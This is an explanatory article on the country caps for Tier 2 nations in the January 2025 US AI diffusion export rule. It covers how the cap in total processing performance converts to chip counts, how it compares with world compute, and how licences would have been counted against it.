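# Country caps on AI chips for Tier 2 nations under the January 2025 US diffusion rule

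## The rule, the three groups of countries and the limit on each

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department set country caps on how much advanced AI computing hardware it would license for export to most of the world's countries. Each capped country had the same allowance for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that AI companies then widely used to train and run their models. The caps were part of a much longer regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which soon became known as the AI diffusion rule. "Diffusion" meant the spread of AI models and chips around the world. Joe Biden's administration issued the rule a week before leaving office, and Donald Trump's administration dropped it before exporters had to comply.

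### Export licences and chips made abroad

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items with both military and civilian uses and decides which destinations, buyers and uses require a licence. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it works out policy on advanced chips with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Even after the first sale, an item's owner may need a licence to send it to a third country or transfer it to another company in the same country.

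The AI chips fell under entry 3A090.a on that list. The entry used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip met the definition if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with enough performance per unit of area. An H100, with a TPP of about 15,831, qualified. A companion entry covered computers containing such chips. Companies could still export processors not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, to most of the world without a licence.

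Few of these chips are made in the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. US export rules still cover such a chip through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The rule also applies if the factory that made the chip, or a major piece of the factory's equipment, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Almost every advanced AI chip meets at least one of these tests because chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and manufacturing tools.

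Before 2025, the version of the rule for advanced chips also depended on destination. It applied only if the seller knew the chip was going to certain groups of countries, including China's. BIS replaced the list of groups with the word "worldwide". Without that change, a licence requirement for Malaysia would not have covered chips shipped there directly from Taiwan.

### A licence for everywhere, and three groups of countries

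The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025; Federal Register, vol. 90, starting at p. 4544) took effect on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which means it became law while the agency was still collecting comments and considering changes. Its central provision required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, including to close allies. The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. This control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and did not affect the country caps.

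The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for every destination, then relaxed the requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which lawyers and journalists came to call Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. The rule's explanatory text and licensing provisions identify the groups only by cross-reference to lists of countries, and use the word "tier" only in "Computer Tier 3", an older and unrelated category for computer exports. BIS's guidance for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and the White House fact sheet released with the rule don't use the word either. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) described a "three-tiered country approach", and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* used the same labels.

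| Common name | Countries | Treatment of licence applications | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 partners: Canada; five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand); and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) | Usually no application needed; otherwise a presumption of approval | None for buyers based there |
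| Tier 2 | Every country in neither of the other groups | Presumption of approval up to the country cap, then a policy of denial | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 |
| Tier 3 | Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial | No allowance |

BIS said it selected Tier 1 countries whose governments had measures against diversion, the leakage of chips to buyers Washington had not approved, and which had an "ecosystem" of firms likely to use advanced AI in the common security interest. Companies based in these countries could buy chips without a licence. The White House told the public that "no restrictions" applied to them, which was slightly overstated, because the buyer first had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most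 advanced models. Once a buyer's chips under this exemption reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS the certificate. The exemption depended on ownership as well as location, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it.

BIS kept its existing strict rules for Tier 3. Here, too, the policy depended on ownership, so a data center in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company faced the same presumption of denial as one in China.

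The caps applied to Tier 2, which consisted of every country not listed in Tier 1 or Tier 3. That was most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, Israel, and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

### The country cap

The rule gave each Tier 2 country a cap, or "allocation", of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,831, so the cap equals about 49,900 of these chips. The White House gave the figure as 50,000 advanced processors per country. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 H100s. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and planned to review the matter annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

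While a country had room left under its cap, BIS would review licence applications under a presumption of approval, meaning it would grant the licence unless it had a particular reason to refuse, such as doubts about where the chips would end up. Once the country had used up its cap, BIS would refuse further applications under a "policy of denial", which leaves an applicant little or no room to argue for an exception. This was stricter than the wording for China, a "presumption of denial", which leaves some room. A large buyer in Portugal would therefore have faced stricter wording than a Chinese buyer after Portugal's cap ran out, but in practice it would have been much better off because it had routes around the cap that Tier 3 buyers lacked.

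The cap applied to what BIS called the installed base, meaning all the counted chips in place at a given time, rather than to the chips shipped each year. If BIS had licensed 500 million TPP for a country in 2025, 290 million would have remained for 2026 and 2027 together. Chips that failed or were resold abroad would have stopped counting. Chips exported before 2025 never counted, so a country that already had large data centers started from zero, just like a country that had none.

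### Routes around the cap

The cap applied only to ordinary licences, and BIS left several other ways to obtain chips. The smallest let any buyer outside Tier 3 without a Tier 3 parent receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, with no licence and no effect on its country's cap. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were of this size, but that refers to the number of orders. A single large data center can hold more computing power than dozens of university clusters, and the cap could affect only the large projects.

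For those, BIS offered approval in advance. A data-center owner that passed a vetting process and accepted security conditions became a validated end user, and its chips no longer counted against the country cap. There were two versions:

- Companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country could seek a universal authorization to build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. They could place up to 7% of their total AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country, and up to 25% in all such countries together.
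- Companies based anywhere outside Tier 3 could seek a national authorization for a single country. Each received its own allowance there, which grew by steps from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027.

The last of these figures equals about 320,000 H100s for one company in one country, more than six times the standard country cap, and several companies could hold such authorizations at once. The cap was therefore a poor guide to the total computing power that a Tier 2 country could host. It limited only the part held by owners that BIS had not vetted, and BIS said it wanted the caps to push companies to apply for approval. How much a country could host beyond the cap in practice depended on how many companies would qualify, and national authorizations also required an arrangement between the host government and the US government.

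### What was new

Earlier controls on AI chips depended on where a chip was going and who would receive it. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for China or for certain named organizations. A year later it extended the requirement to further countries of concern, and to companies with parent companies in China or other Tier 3 countries, wherever they operated. In both cases BIS reasoned that even small numbers of chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service, so it made no sense to set an acceptable quantity. A Malaysian or Brazilian company buying chips for its own data center generally needed no licence.

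By January 2025 BIS had a second concern, which, unlike the first, depended on the number of chips. Training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips. BIS argued that these clusters, or the models trained on them, could be stolen or misused even in friendly countries, though the risk varied by country. It also cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. BIS was not concerned about either risk from a few hundred chips in Brazil. It therefore capped Tier 2 countries at a quantity that it believed would let them develop "any AI models short of the frontier" while keeping the largest clusters in Tier 1 or under vetted owners.

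BIS had already opened a validated end-user program to vet data centers in October 2024, but the country quotas were new. They applied to countries that were not adversaries of the United States, including some treaty allies, and an otherwise acceptable sale could fail because earlier buyers in the same country had used up the quota.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A new regulation formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which the law firm Morrison Foerster published that day.

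## What 790 million units of processing performance meant in chips

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), so each chip counted against it in proportion to its rated speed. A cap on the number of chips would have let each country buy more computing power every time Nvidia released a faster one. Under the TPP cap, the number of chips a country could buy depended on which model it chose and how the rating worked.

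### The formula

BIS adopted the measure in October 2023, when it rewrote entry 3A090 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technical notes to the entry define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of the work of training or running a neural network. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the 2 in the formula converts MacTOPS to the trillions of operations per second listed on their data sheets. For an order of many chips, the exporter added up the chips' ratings, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules.

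Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip multiplies. Most AI chips can work with several lengths, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, which leaves TPP unchanged. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, both giving a TPP of about 15,830. When TPP differs between bit lengths, the technical notes require the highest value.

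Nvidia's data sheets often list speeds twice as high as these, for sparse operations. If developers set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. According to Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), removing weights this way tends to make the model less accurate and requires extra training effort. BIS counts only dense operations, where the chip skips nothing. Had it counted sparse ones, an H100 would have had a TPP of about 31,660, and the cap would have allowed only 25,000 of them.

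Even the dense figure is a theoretical peak. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the H100's highest sustainable speed more than 25% below its advertised speed. They thought the rule might lead Nvidia and AMD to advertise more realistic speeds, since inflated ones used up a customer's allowance faster.

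TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so the cap would have allowed a country 49,901 of either. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, fell below the thresholds in 3A090 and would not have counted toward the cap.

### From TPP to 50,000 H100s

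Patel and colleagues used an H100 speed of 1,978.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The conversion takes two steps:

- 1,978.9 × 8 = 15,831.2 TPP per chip
- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,831.2 = 49,901 chips

BIS appears to have started with a round number of chips and converted it into TPP, which would explain the odd figure of 790 million. The cap equals exactly 50,000 chips at 15,800 TPP each, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave this limit and others in round numbers of "advanced GPUs", the graphics processors used for AI.

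The rule's other limits also fit the idea that BIS started from a number of H100s. The H100's 16-bit speed, rounded to 989 trillion operations per second, gives a TPP of 15,824. Multiplying that by 1,700 gives 26.9 million, the yearly allowance for small orders, and multiplying it by 320,000 gives 5.064 billion, the largest allowance for a national validated end user. For 50,000 chips, the total is 791.2 million, slightly above the cap, so BIS would have had to round it down. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the rule never mentions a number of H100s.

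### The same cap in newer chips

Nvidia was already replacing the H100 when BIS issued the rule. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) converted the cap into 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s. Harithas started from a round 50,000 H100s, which is slightly more than the cap. Dividing the 790 million directly gives 21,944 B200s or 13,166 GB300s, and Patel and colleagues published the same GB300 figure.

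The table below uses the dense speeds in Nvidia's specifications. GB200 and GB300 are strictly the names of modules that combine these GPUs with a CPU, but the table follows analysts in using them for the individual GPUs.

| Nvidia chip | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Chips within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | No 4-bit mode | 49,901 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 21,944 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 19,750 |
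| GB300 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 13,166 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 140,000 or 200,000 | 5,642 or 3,950 |

Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after the GB300, when the research institute Epoch AI reported on global computing capacity in October 2026. Rubin has two possible processing performance ratings because Nvidia advertises two 4-bit speeds, 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. The chip reaches the higher speed by compressing data as it works, and it is unclear whether BIS would have counted that as a dense speed.

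Chips from other companies counted the same way. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the cap would have covered between 21,000 and 22,000 TPUv7s.

Harithas also projected how many chips the cap would allow in 2027. AI hardware had been doubling in performance every 1.9 years, which multiplies performance by about 2.07 over two years. At that rate, the cap would fall from 13,192 chips to 6,373. Harithas cautioned that the next generations might improve faster or slower, and Rubin improved faster. Even on its lower rating, a Rubin chip has 2.3 times the TPP of a GB300, and it arrived a year before the projection's date.

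### GB300s and 4-bit speed

Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, but on the GB300 the speed triples, from 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits to 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Although a GB300 is no faster than a GB200 at 8 bits, it used up 50% more of the cap because BIS took the highest result across bit lengths.

A country that filled its cap with GB300s would therefore have had a third less 8-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s. Its 13,166 GB300s would have matched about 33,300 H100s in 8-bit speed.

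How much this mattered depended on what the country wanted the chips for. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, because running a model tolerates low precision better than training does. According to Epoch AI's account of how it counts chips, 8-bit formats are widely used both for running models and for training at the major labs. For a buyer who wanted GB300s for 8-bit training, a third of the allowance would have gone to speed that the training run could not use. The buyer could have avoided this by choosing GB200s, at least while Nvidia still sold them.

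The penalty might also have shrunk with time, since developers can train partly in 4 bits and Nvidia now advertises a 4-bit training speed for Rubin. But in 2025, improvements aimed mostly at running models used up the cap as fast as improvements that helped with training. By January 2026, the B300 generation, which includes the GB300, accounted for most of the AI computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

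### Whether the cap shrank

Harithas described the falling chip counts as the "shrinking reality" of the cap and argued that they showed "how quickly nominally generous caps become more restrictive". The counts are right, apart from the small rounding difference, but they don't support this conclusion, because 13,166 GB300s have the same total TPP as 49,901 H100s. Each GB300 is 3.8 times as powerful as an H100.

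The number of chips is a poor measure of what the cap allowed, as Nvidia's B30A shows. Nvidia planned this chip for China with half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The cap would have allowed a country to buy twice as many B30As as B300s, but they would have provided the same total computing power for the same money.

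Patel and colleagues more accurately wrote that the TPP limit "freezes in time" the computing power available to a country without validated end users. Apart from the GB300's 4-bit penalty, the cap's value did not fall in absolute terms, but it stayed fixed while everyone else's computing power grew.

A fixed amount of TPP may even have become more useful for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6 times. Newer chips move data faster, both from memory and between chips, which TPP doesn't measure. Some of that gain would have gone to offset the GB300's higher rating, and Epoch AI's figures don't show how much would have been left for a country at its cap.

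### The cap as a share of world computing power

Comparing the cap with the world total better shows how far a capped country would have fallen behind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the total had tripled during the year. That implies a total of about 6.7 million at the start of 2025, when BIS issued the rule. One country's cap equalled about 0.75% of that.

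By the end of 2025, the cap equaled 0.25% of the world total. Epoch AI's growth rates imply a total of around 40 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. Multiplying its estimate of 16 million for the third quarter of 2025 by a year's growth of 2.6 times gives 42 million. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, and assuming quarterly sales grow 2.5 times a year, as Epoch AI has observed since 2024, gives 39 million by the third quarter of 2026. On either figure, the cap would be roughly 0.12% of the total, a sixth of its original share. If sales kept growing at that pace, the total would pass 120 million by the end of 2027, and the cap would equal about 0.04% of it.

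| Date | World total, in H100-equivalents | One country's cap as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 6.7 million | 0.75% |
| End of 2025 | About 20 million | 0.25% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40 million | 0.12% |
| End of 2027, if growth continues | About 120 million | 0.04% |

These shares are approximate. Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, and some had not yet been installed. It estimated that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which would put the cap at 0.3% to 0.4% of working capacity. It also compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the cap used TPP. The two methods give the same result for H100s, B200s and GB200s, but a country that had bought only GB300s would have had a share one-third smaller than the table shows.

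Measuring the cap as a share of the world total also makes it look smaller than it was for most countries, because most of the hardware is in two countries. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for all other countries combined. If that split already held at the start of 2025, the 18% came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. One country's cap equalled 4% of that, a big addition for a country with no large data centers.

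The cap quickly shrank relative to the largest AI projects, however. In September 2024, the world's biggest AI data center was Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. It held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or twice the country cap. By February 2025, a month after BIS issued the rule, it held 200,000, and by June another site had reached 300,000. OpenAI's total, spread across many data centers, rose from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so the cap fell from an eighth of the company's computing power to about a thirty-fourth.

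By 2026, a country's three-year allowance was less than chipmakers shipped in a day. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of that year, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPUs it makes with Google, equal to 40 country caps.

### The cost of a full allocation

Faster chips also made it cheaper to reach the cap. Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI used H100 prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. At the 2025 price, the 49,901 H100s in a full allocation would have cost $1.3 billion.

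By the last quarter of 2025, few buyers were still choosing H100s. Customers spent about $0.6 billion on H100s and H200s that quarter and $32 billion on GB300s, which offered 2.3 times as much TPP per dollar. A full allocation of GB300s would have cost about $560 million. The average for all AI chips sold that quarter was about 1.4 TPP per dollar, almost the same as for the GB300.

| Chip | Approximate cost of 790 million TPP, at late-2025 prices |
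|---|---|
| H100 | $1.3 billion |
| GB200 | $740 million |
| GB300 | $560 million |

These prices cover the chips alone. A working data center also needs servers, networking equipment, a building and a power supply. Patel and colleagues put the investment for a cluster of 13,000 GB300s at around $1 billion, or about $77,000 per chip. That is nearly twice the price implied by Epoch AI's figures, so it presumably includes some of this other equipment.

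Patel and colleagues pointed out that a single cloud provider building a cluster of 20,000 GB200s in 2025 could have used up a country's entire three-year cap.

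## How export licences were counted against a country's cap

BIS planned to keep a running total of the processing performance it had licensed for each country and refuse further applications once the total reached 790 million TPP. The provision, § 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(B), appears in eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is only a few sentences long, and its wording differs in several places from the preamble, BIS's explanation printed before the regulation in the Federal Register. Most of the differences would have changed the total only slightly. The most serious uncertainty concerns companies that build data centers outside their home country, because on some readings large buyers could have escaped the cap.

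### From purchase order to licence

Suppose a Polish cloud company without validated status had ordered 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026, 8,000 for a data center in Warsaw and 2,000 for one in Lisbon. Poland and Portugal were both capped, and each part of the order was too large for the small-order exemption, so the seller would have needed licences for both.

Before applying for a licence, the seller needed a purchase order or an equally firm contract for the actual number of chips. The buyer could make the order conditional on the licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the licence would generally cover no more than the quantity on the purchase order. This would have made it hard for a seller to claim part of a country's cap before finding a customer, although BIS did not give that as its reason.

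The seller then had to file a separate application for each capped country and enter the combined TPP of the chips going there. BIS encouraged applicants to attach a letter showing the calculation. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the Polish application would have been for 288 million TPP and the Portuguese one for 72 million. If these were each country's first licences, Poland would have had 502 million left and Portugal 718 million.

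While room remained under the cap, BIS would have reviewed both applications under a presumption of approval. The licences would generally have been valid for one year, compared with four years for most exports. A seller supplying a data center over several years would have had to request a longer term or an extension.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to track each country's cap from the purchase orders and publish the results. It set up a dashboard on its guidance page, with a table of each country's allocation and the total processing performance (TPP) licensed to date. BIS promised these figures "in aggregate", so a company could have seen how much of Poland's cap was left but not which buyers had used the rest. The page's last update is dated 15 January 2025, four months before exporters had to comply.

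BIS reserved no part of the cap for particular buyers or for the host government, so companies that placed firm orders early could have used all of it, even if the government had other plans. BIS did not explain how it would treat an order larger than what remained of the cap. If Poland had had 100 million TPP remaining when the application for 288 million arrived, BIS might have refused it or licensed only the 2,777 chips that fit within the cap.

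Once a country's cap was full, the regulation set a "policy of denial" for further licence applications. An earlier passage of the preamble uses the softer "presumption of denial" for large quantities of chips, as does *The Parting Blow*, an analysis of the rule by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff. The regulation's wording carries more weight, and the preamble's passage on country allocations matches it.

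ArentFox Schiff predicted that giving every country the same allocation would be "a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS." The paperwork alone hardly supports that description, since BIS estimated that the entire rule would add 800 submissions. Planning would have been a bigger problem than paperwork, because a company could sign a contract while the dashboard showed plenty of room and still lose the sale if other sellers' licences filled the cap first.

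### Three years or one

The cap covered 2025 through 2027 as a whole, but one sentence of the preamble describes BIS adding up the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year." Read alone, that sentence suggests a separate cap of 790 million TPP for each year, which would have allowed a country 2.37 billion TPP over the three years, or about 149,700 H100s.

The rest of the rule contradicts this reading. Under the regulation, which normally prevails over its preamble, BIS totals licences "cumulatively beginning in 2025", and another passage of the preamble sets a single allocation for the entire period. The White House figure of 50,000 chips per country is consistent only with a single cap covering all three years. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence research institute, also calls the cap a "one-time allowance".

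BIS also gave two dates for the start of the count. The dashboard page gives 1 January 2025, while the preamble gives the rule's effective date, 13 January. The regulation fits the earlier date, since it excludes only chips exported "before 2025". Twelve days of shipments would rarely have made much difference to a three-year total.

For four months after the rule was published, until 15 May 2025, a seller could still ship chips to Malaysia without a licence. A shipment already on its way that day needed no licence if it arrived by 16 June. The preamble describes BIS counting "exports and reexports" against the cap, which would include these chips, but under the regulation itself BIS counts only chips it had licensed, which would leave them out.

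Under the regulation's wording, a Malaysian buyer could have imported any number of H100s during those months without using any of Malaysia's cap. BIS had required licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2023, so licences for buyers there would have counted from January. The regulation's method was also more practical, because BIS would have had no licence applications or purchase orders from which to count unlicensed shipments.

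### Licensed chips and installed chips

BIS defined the cap as a limit on a country's installed base of chips, but planned to measure that base by adding up licences. Over time, the licensed total would have increasingly differed from the actual installed base.

If a buyer had cancelled an order after BIS approved it, the licensed total would still have included the chips, even though none had arrived. Requiring firm purchase orders and limiting licences to a year would have made such cases less common. But BIS set out no procedure for returning the unused TPP to the country's allowance when a licence expired.

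BIS stated in the preamble that chips would stop counting towards the installed base after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale." The regulation contains this provision for nationally validated companies but not for country caps, and the eCFR still showed none for the caps in June 2026. Validated companies also had to report on these losses twice a year. The rule did not require a similar report from buyers with ordinary licences, although BIS could have made one a licence condition.

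Breakdowns alone would probably have freed little of the cap by the end of 2027, because even the first licensed chips would have been less than three years old. If a tenth of all licensed chips had failed, a country at its cap could have replaced about 5,000 H100s. Resale could have involved more chips, and the two texts lead to different totals when chips are resold.

A company that sold its chips to another company in the same country would generally have needed a new licence, even for a small sale, because the small-order exemption did not cover transfers within a country. If BIS had followed the preamble, it would have subtracted the seller's chips and added the buyer's, leaving the country's total unchanged, whereas adding up licences would have counted the same chips twice. Chips imported before 2025 did not count when they were imported, but a licence to resell them in 2026 might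 have added them to the total.

Validation could also have caused double counting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a company, ABC, whose licensed chips count against the host country's cap until it becomes a nationally validated end user, when it gets its own separate allocation. BIS did not make clear how the chips ABC already had would then be counted.

If BIS had licensed 300 million TPP for ABC before validating it, the country might have got back all of that room under its cap, or none of it. ABC's own allocation was also a limit on its installed base, so its old chips would probably have counted against that allocation. Leaving them in the country's total would have counted the same chips against both limits. Returning the room would have given governments a good reason to help their largest data-center companies through vetting.

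### Companies that build abroad

The Polish company's order for its Lisbon data center could have counted against either Portugal's cap or Poland's. The paragraph on country caps applied both to chips going to a capped country and to chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one, wherever it was buying. BIS probably meant to count the order against Portugal's cap, because the regulation totals licences by destination and the guidance page refers to the "host country's" allocation.

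Neither phrase settles which cap applied, if any, when a company headquartered in Poland built in Germany. The seller would still have needed a licence, because companies from capped countries could not use the licence exemption for Tier 1, but Germany had no cap. BIS could have counted the chips against Poland's cap, which would explain why the paragraph mentions headquarters. Or it could have counted them against no cap, which follows from totalling licences by destination.

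A neighbouring paragraph gives a presumption of approval, with no limit on quantity, to any application for chips going to a Tier 1 country. The Polish company's German data center fits both that paragraph and the one on caps. If BIS had applied the more generous paragraph, companies from capped countries could have avoided the cap by building in Tier 1 countries. That would have been compatible with BIS's aim of keeping the largest clusters in Tier 1 countries, but the words about headquarters would have served little purpose.

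The same overlap affects an American company without validated status that wanted to build in Warsaw. The paragraph on Tier 1 also covers companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries, wherever they buy, so the company would have had a presumption of approval for any quantity. But under the paragraph on caps, that presumption would have applied only while Poland had room left under its cap.

The government's explanations conflict on whether the caps applied to the American company. The preamble describes the caps as applying to buyers with headquarters outside Tier 1, which would exempt the company. The White House described them as applying to unvalidated buyers "located outside of close allies", which would include its Warsaw data center. BIS's guidance page counts any licensed chips against the host country's cap, with no exception for American owners. The company's chips might therefore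 have used up Poland's cap without the company itself being subject to refusal under it.

The cap most likely applied to the American company. Otherwise the company could have built as much as it liked in Poland on ordinary licences, and would have had little reason to accept universal validation, with its security conditions and 7% limit for each country. BIS never settled this in the regulation. By June 2026 it had added a sentence explaining which policy applied when an application fell under more than one, but only for applications covered by the Tier 3 policy.

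### What did not count

Some chips stayed outside the total because their buyers needed no ordinary licence. There were three main exemptions of this kind.

#### Small orders

The yearly small-order allowance was 26.9 million TPP, enough for 1,699 H100s or 448 GB300s. It applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips also had to go directly to the buyer.

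*New BIS License Type C75*, a notice about the US electronic system for export declarations, announced a separate code for these small orders and repeated that sales through distributors did not qualify. Before shipping, the seller had to obtain a statement that the buyer had not used up its yearly allowance. The seller also had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export, and buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the limit. BIS could therefore monitor these orders even though it did not count them against the country's cap.

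Since the allowance renewed every January, one buyer could have imported 80.7 million TPP over three years, or about 5,100 H100s. Ten such buyers could have imported slightly more than one country's entire cap. The rule did not prevent a company from using this allowance alongside an ordinary licence, so our Polish company could have imported 747 of its B200s as a small order and applied for a licence for the rest.

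Owners based in Tier 1 could also count a small order against the allowance of a different company that would operate the chips. An American owner working with several local operators could therefore have imported more chips than one company's yearly limit allowed.

#### Chips in factories and warehouses

Companies could also receive chips without using the cap if they were developing or producing AI hardware, or storing it before sale. BIS created this exemption to limit disruption to supply chains. Without it, a server factory in Mexico could have used up the country's cap, equivalent to 49,901 H100s, on chips that were only passing through. At eight H100s per server, the factory would have reached the cap after about 6,200 servers.

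The exemption covered private companies only, so a factory controlled by a foreign government could not have used it. The company could not use the chips to train AI models while it held them, and suppliers had to record how many chips entered and left each site, updating the records at least every six months. If a finished server then went to an unvalidated buyer in a capped country under an ordinary licence, it would have counted against that country's cap.

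#### Validated end users

The largest exemption by far was for chips owned by validated companies, whoever owned the building that housed them. If a validated American cloud provider had rented space from a local telecom company, the provider's chips would not have counted against the cap. If a company other than the owner operated the chips, that company needed validation too.

A nationally validated company had a separate limit, which started below the country cap and exceeded it from the second quarter of 2025. *Silent Saboteurs*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), puts the starting limit at roughly 40,000 H100s.

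| Period | Limit for one nationally validated company, in H100-equivalents | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| 2027 | 320,000 | 6.4 |

In any one capped country, a universally validated company could have at most 7% of all the AI hardware that it, its parent companies and its subsidiaries owned. The amount allowed would have risen as that total grew, while the country cap stayed the same.

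### A worked national total

The table shows how much computing power a capped country could have acquired by the end of 2027 if it had filled its cap and the cap had not been raised. It also assumes that BIS had validated two companies to build there, one nationally and one universally, and that ten other companies each used the full small-order allowance every year.

| Route | Assumption | TPP | H100-equivalents |
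|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | Fully used | 790 million | 49,901 |
| One nationally validated company | At its 2027 limit | 5,064 million | 319,875 |
| One universally validated company | Owns 1 million H100-equivalents worldwide and places 7% in the country | 1,108 million | 70,000 |
| Small orders | Ten buyers at the yearly limit for three years | 807 million | 50,976 |
| Total | | 7,769 million | 490,752 |

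The cap accounts for about a tenth of the 490,000 total, and the nationally validated company for almost two-thirds. This fits the IDSA brief's view that national validation was the main way for capped countries to obtain advanced chips. On the same assumptions, the country could have held about 237,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a fifth of them under the cap. The cap's share would have fallen over the next two years mainly because the national limit more than tripled.

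The rule would have allowed these quantities, but a country might have built far less because it would also have needed electricity, money and customers for the chips. The total leaves out hardware installed before 2025, chips below the control threshold and any increase in the cap under a government agreement.

The assumption of a million H100-equivalents for the universally validated company is reasonable for the time of the rule but low for later years. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The world total was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2025, so those shares imply an average of 840,000 to 950,000 per company. By the end of the year, the total was about 20 million and the average was around 2.8 million.

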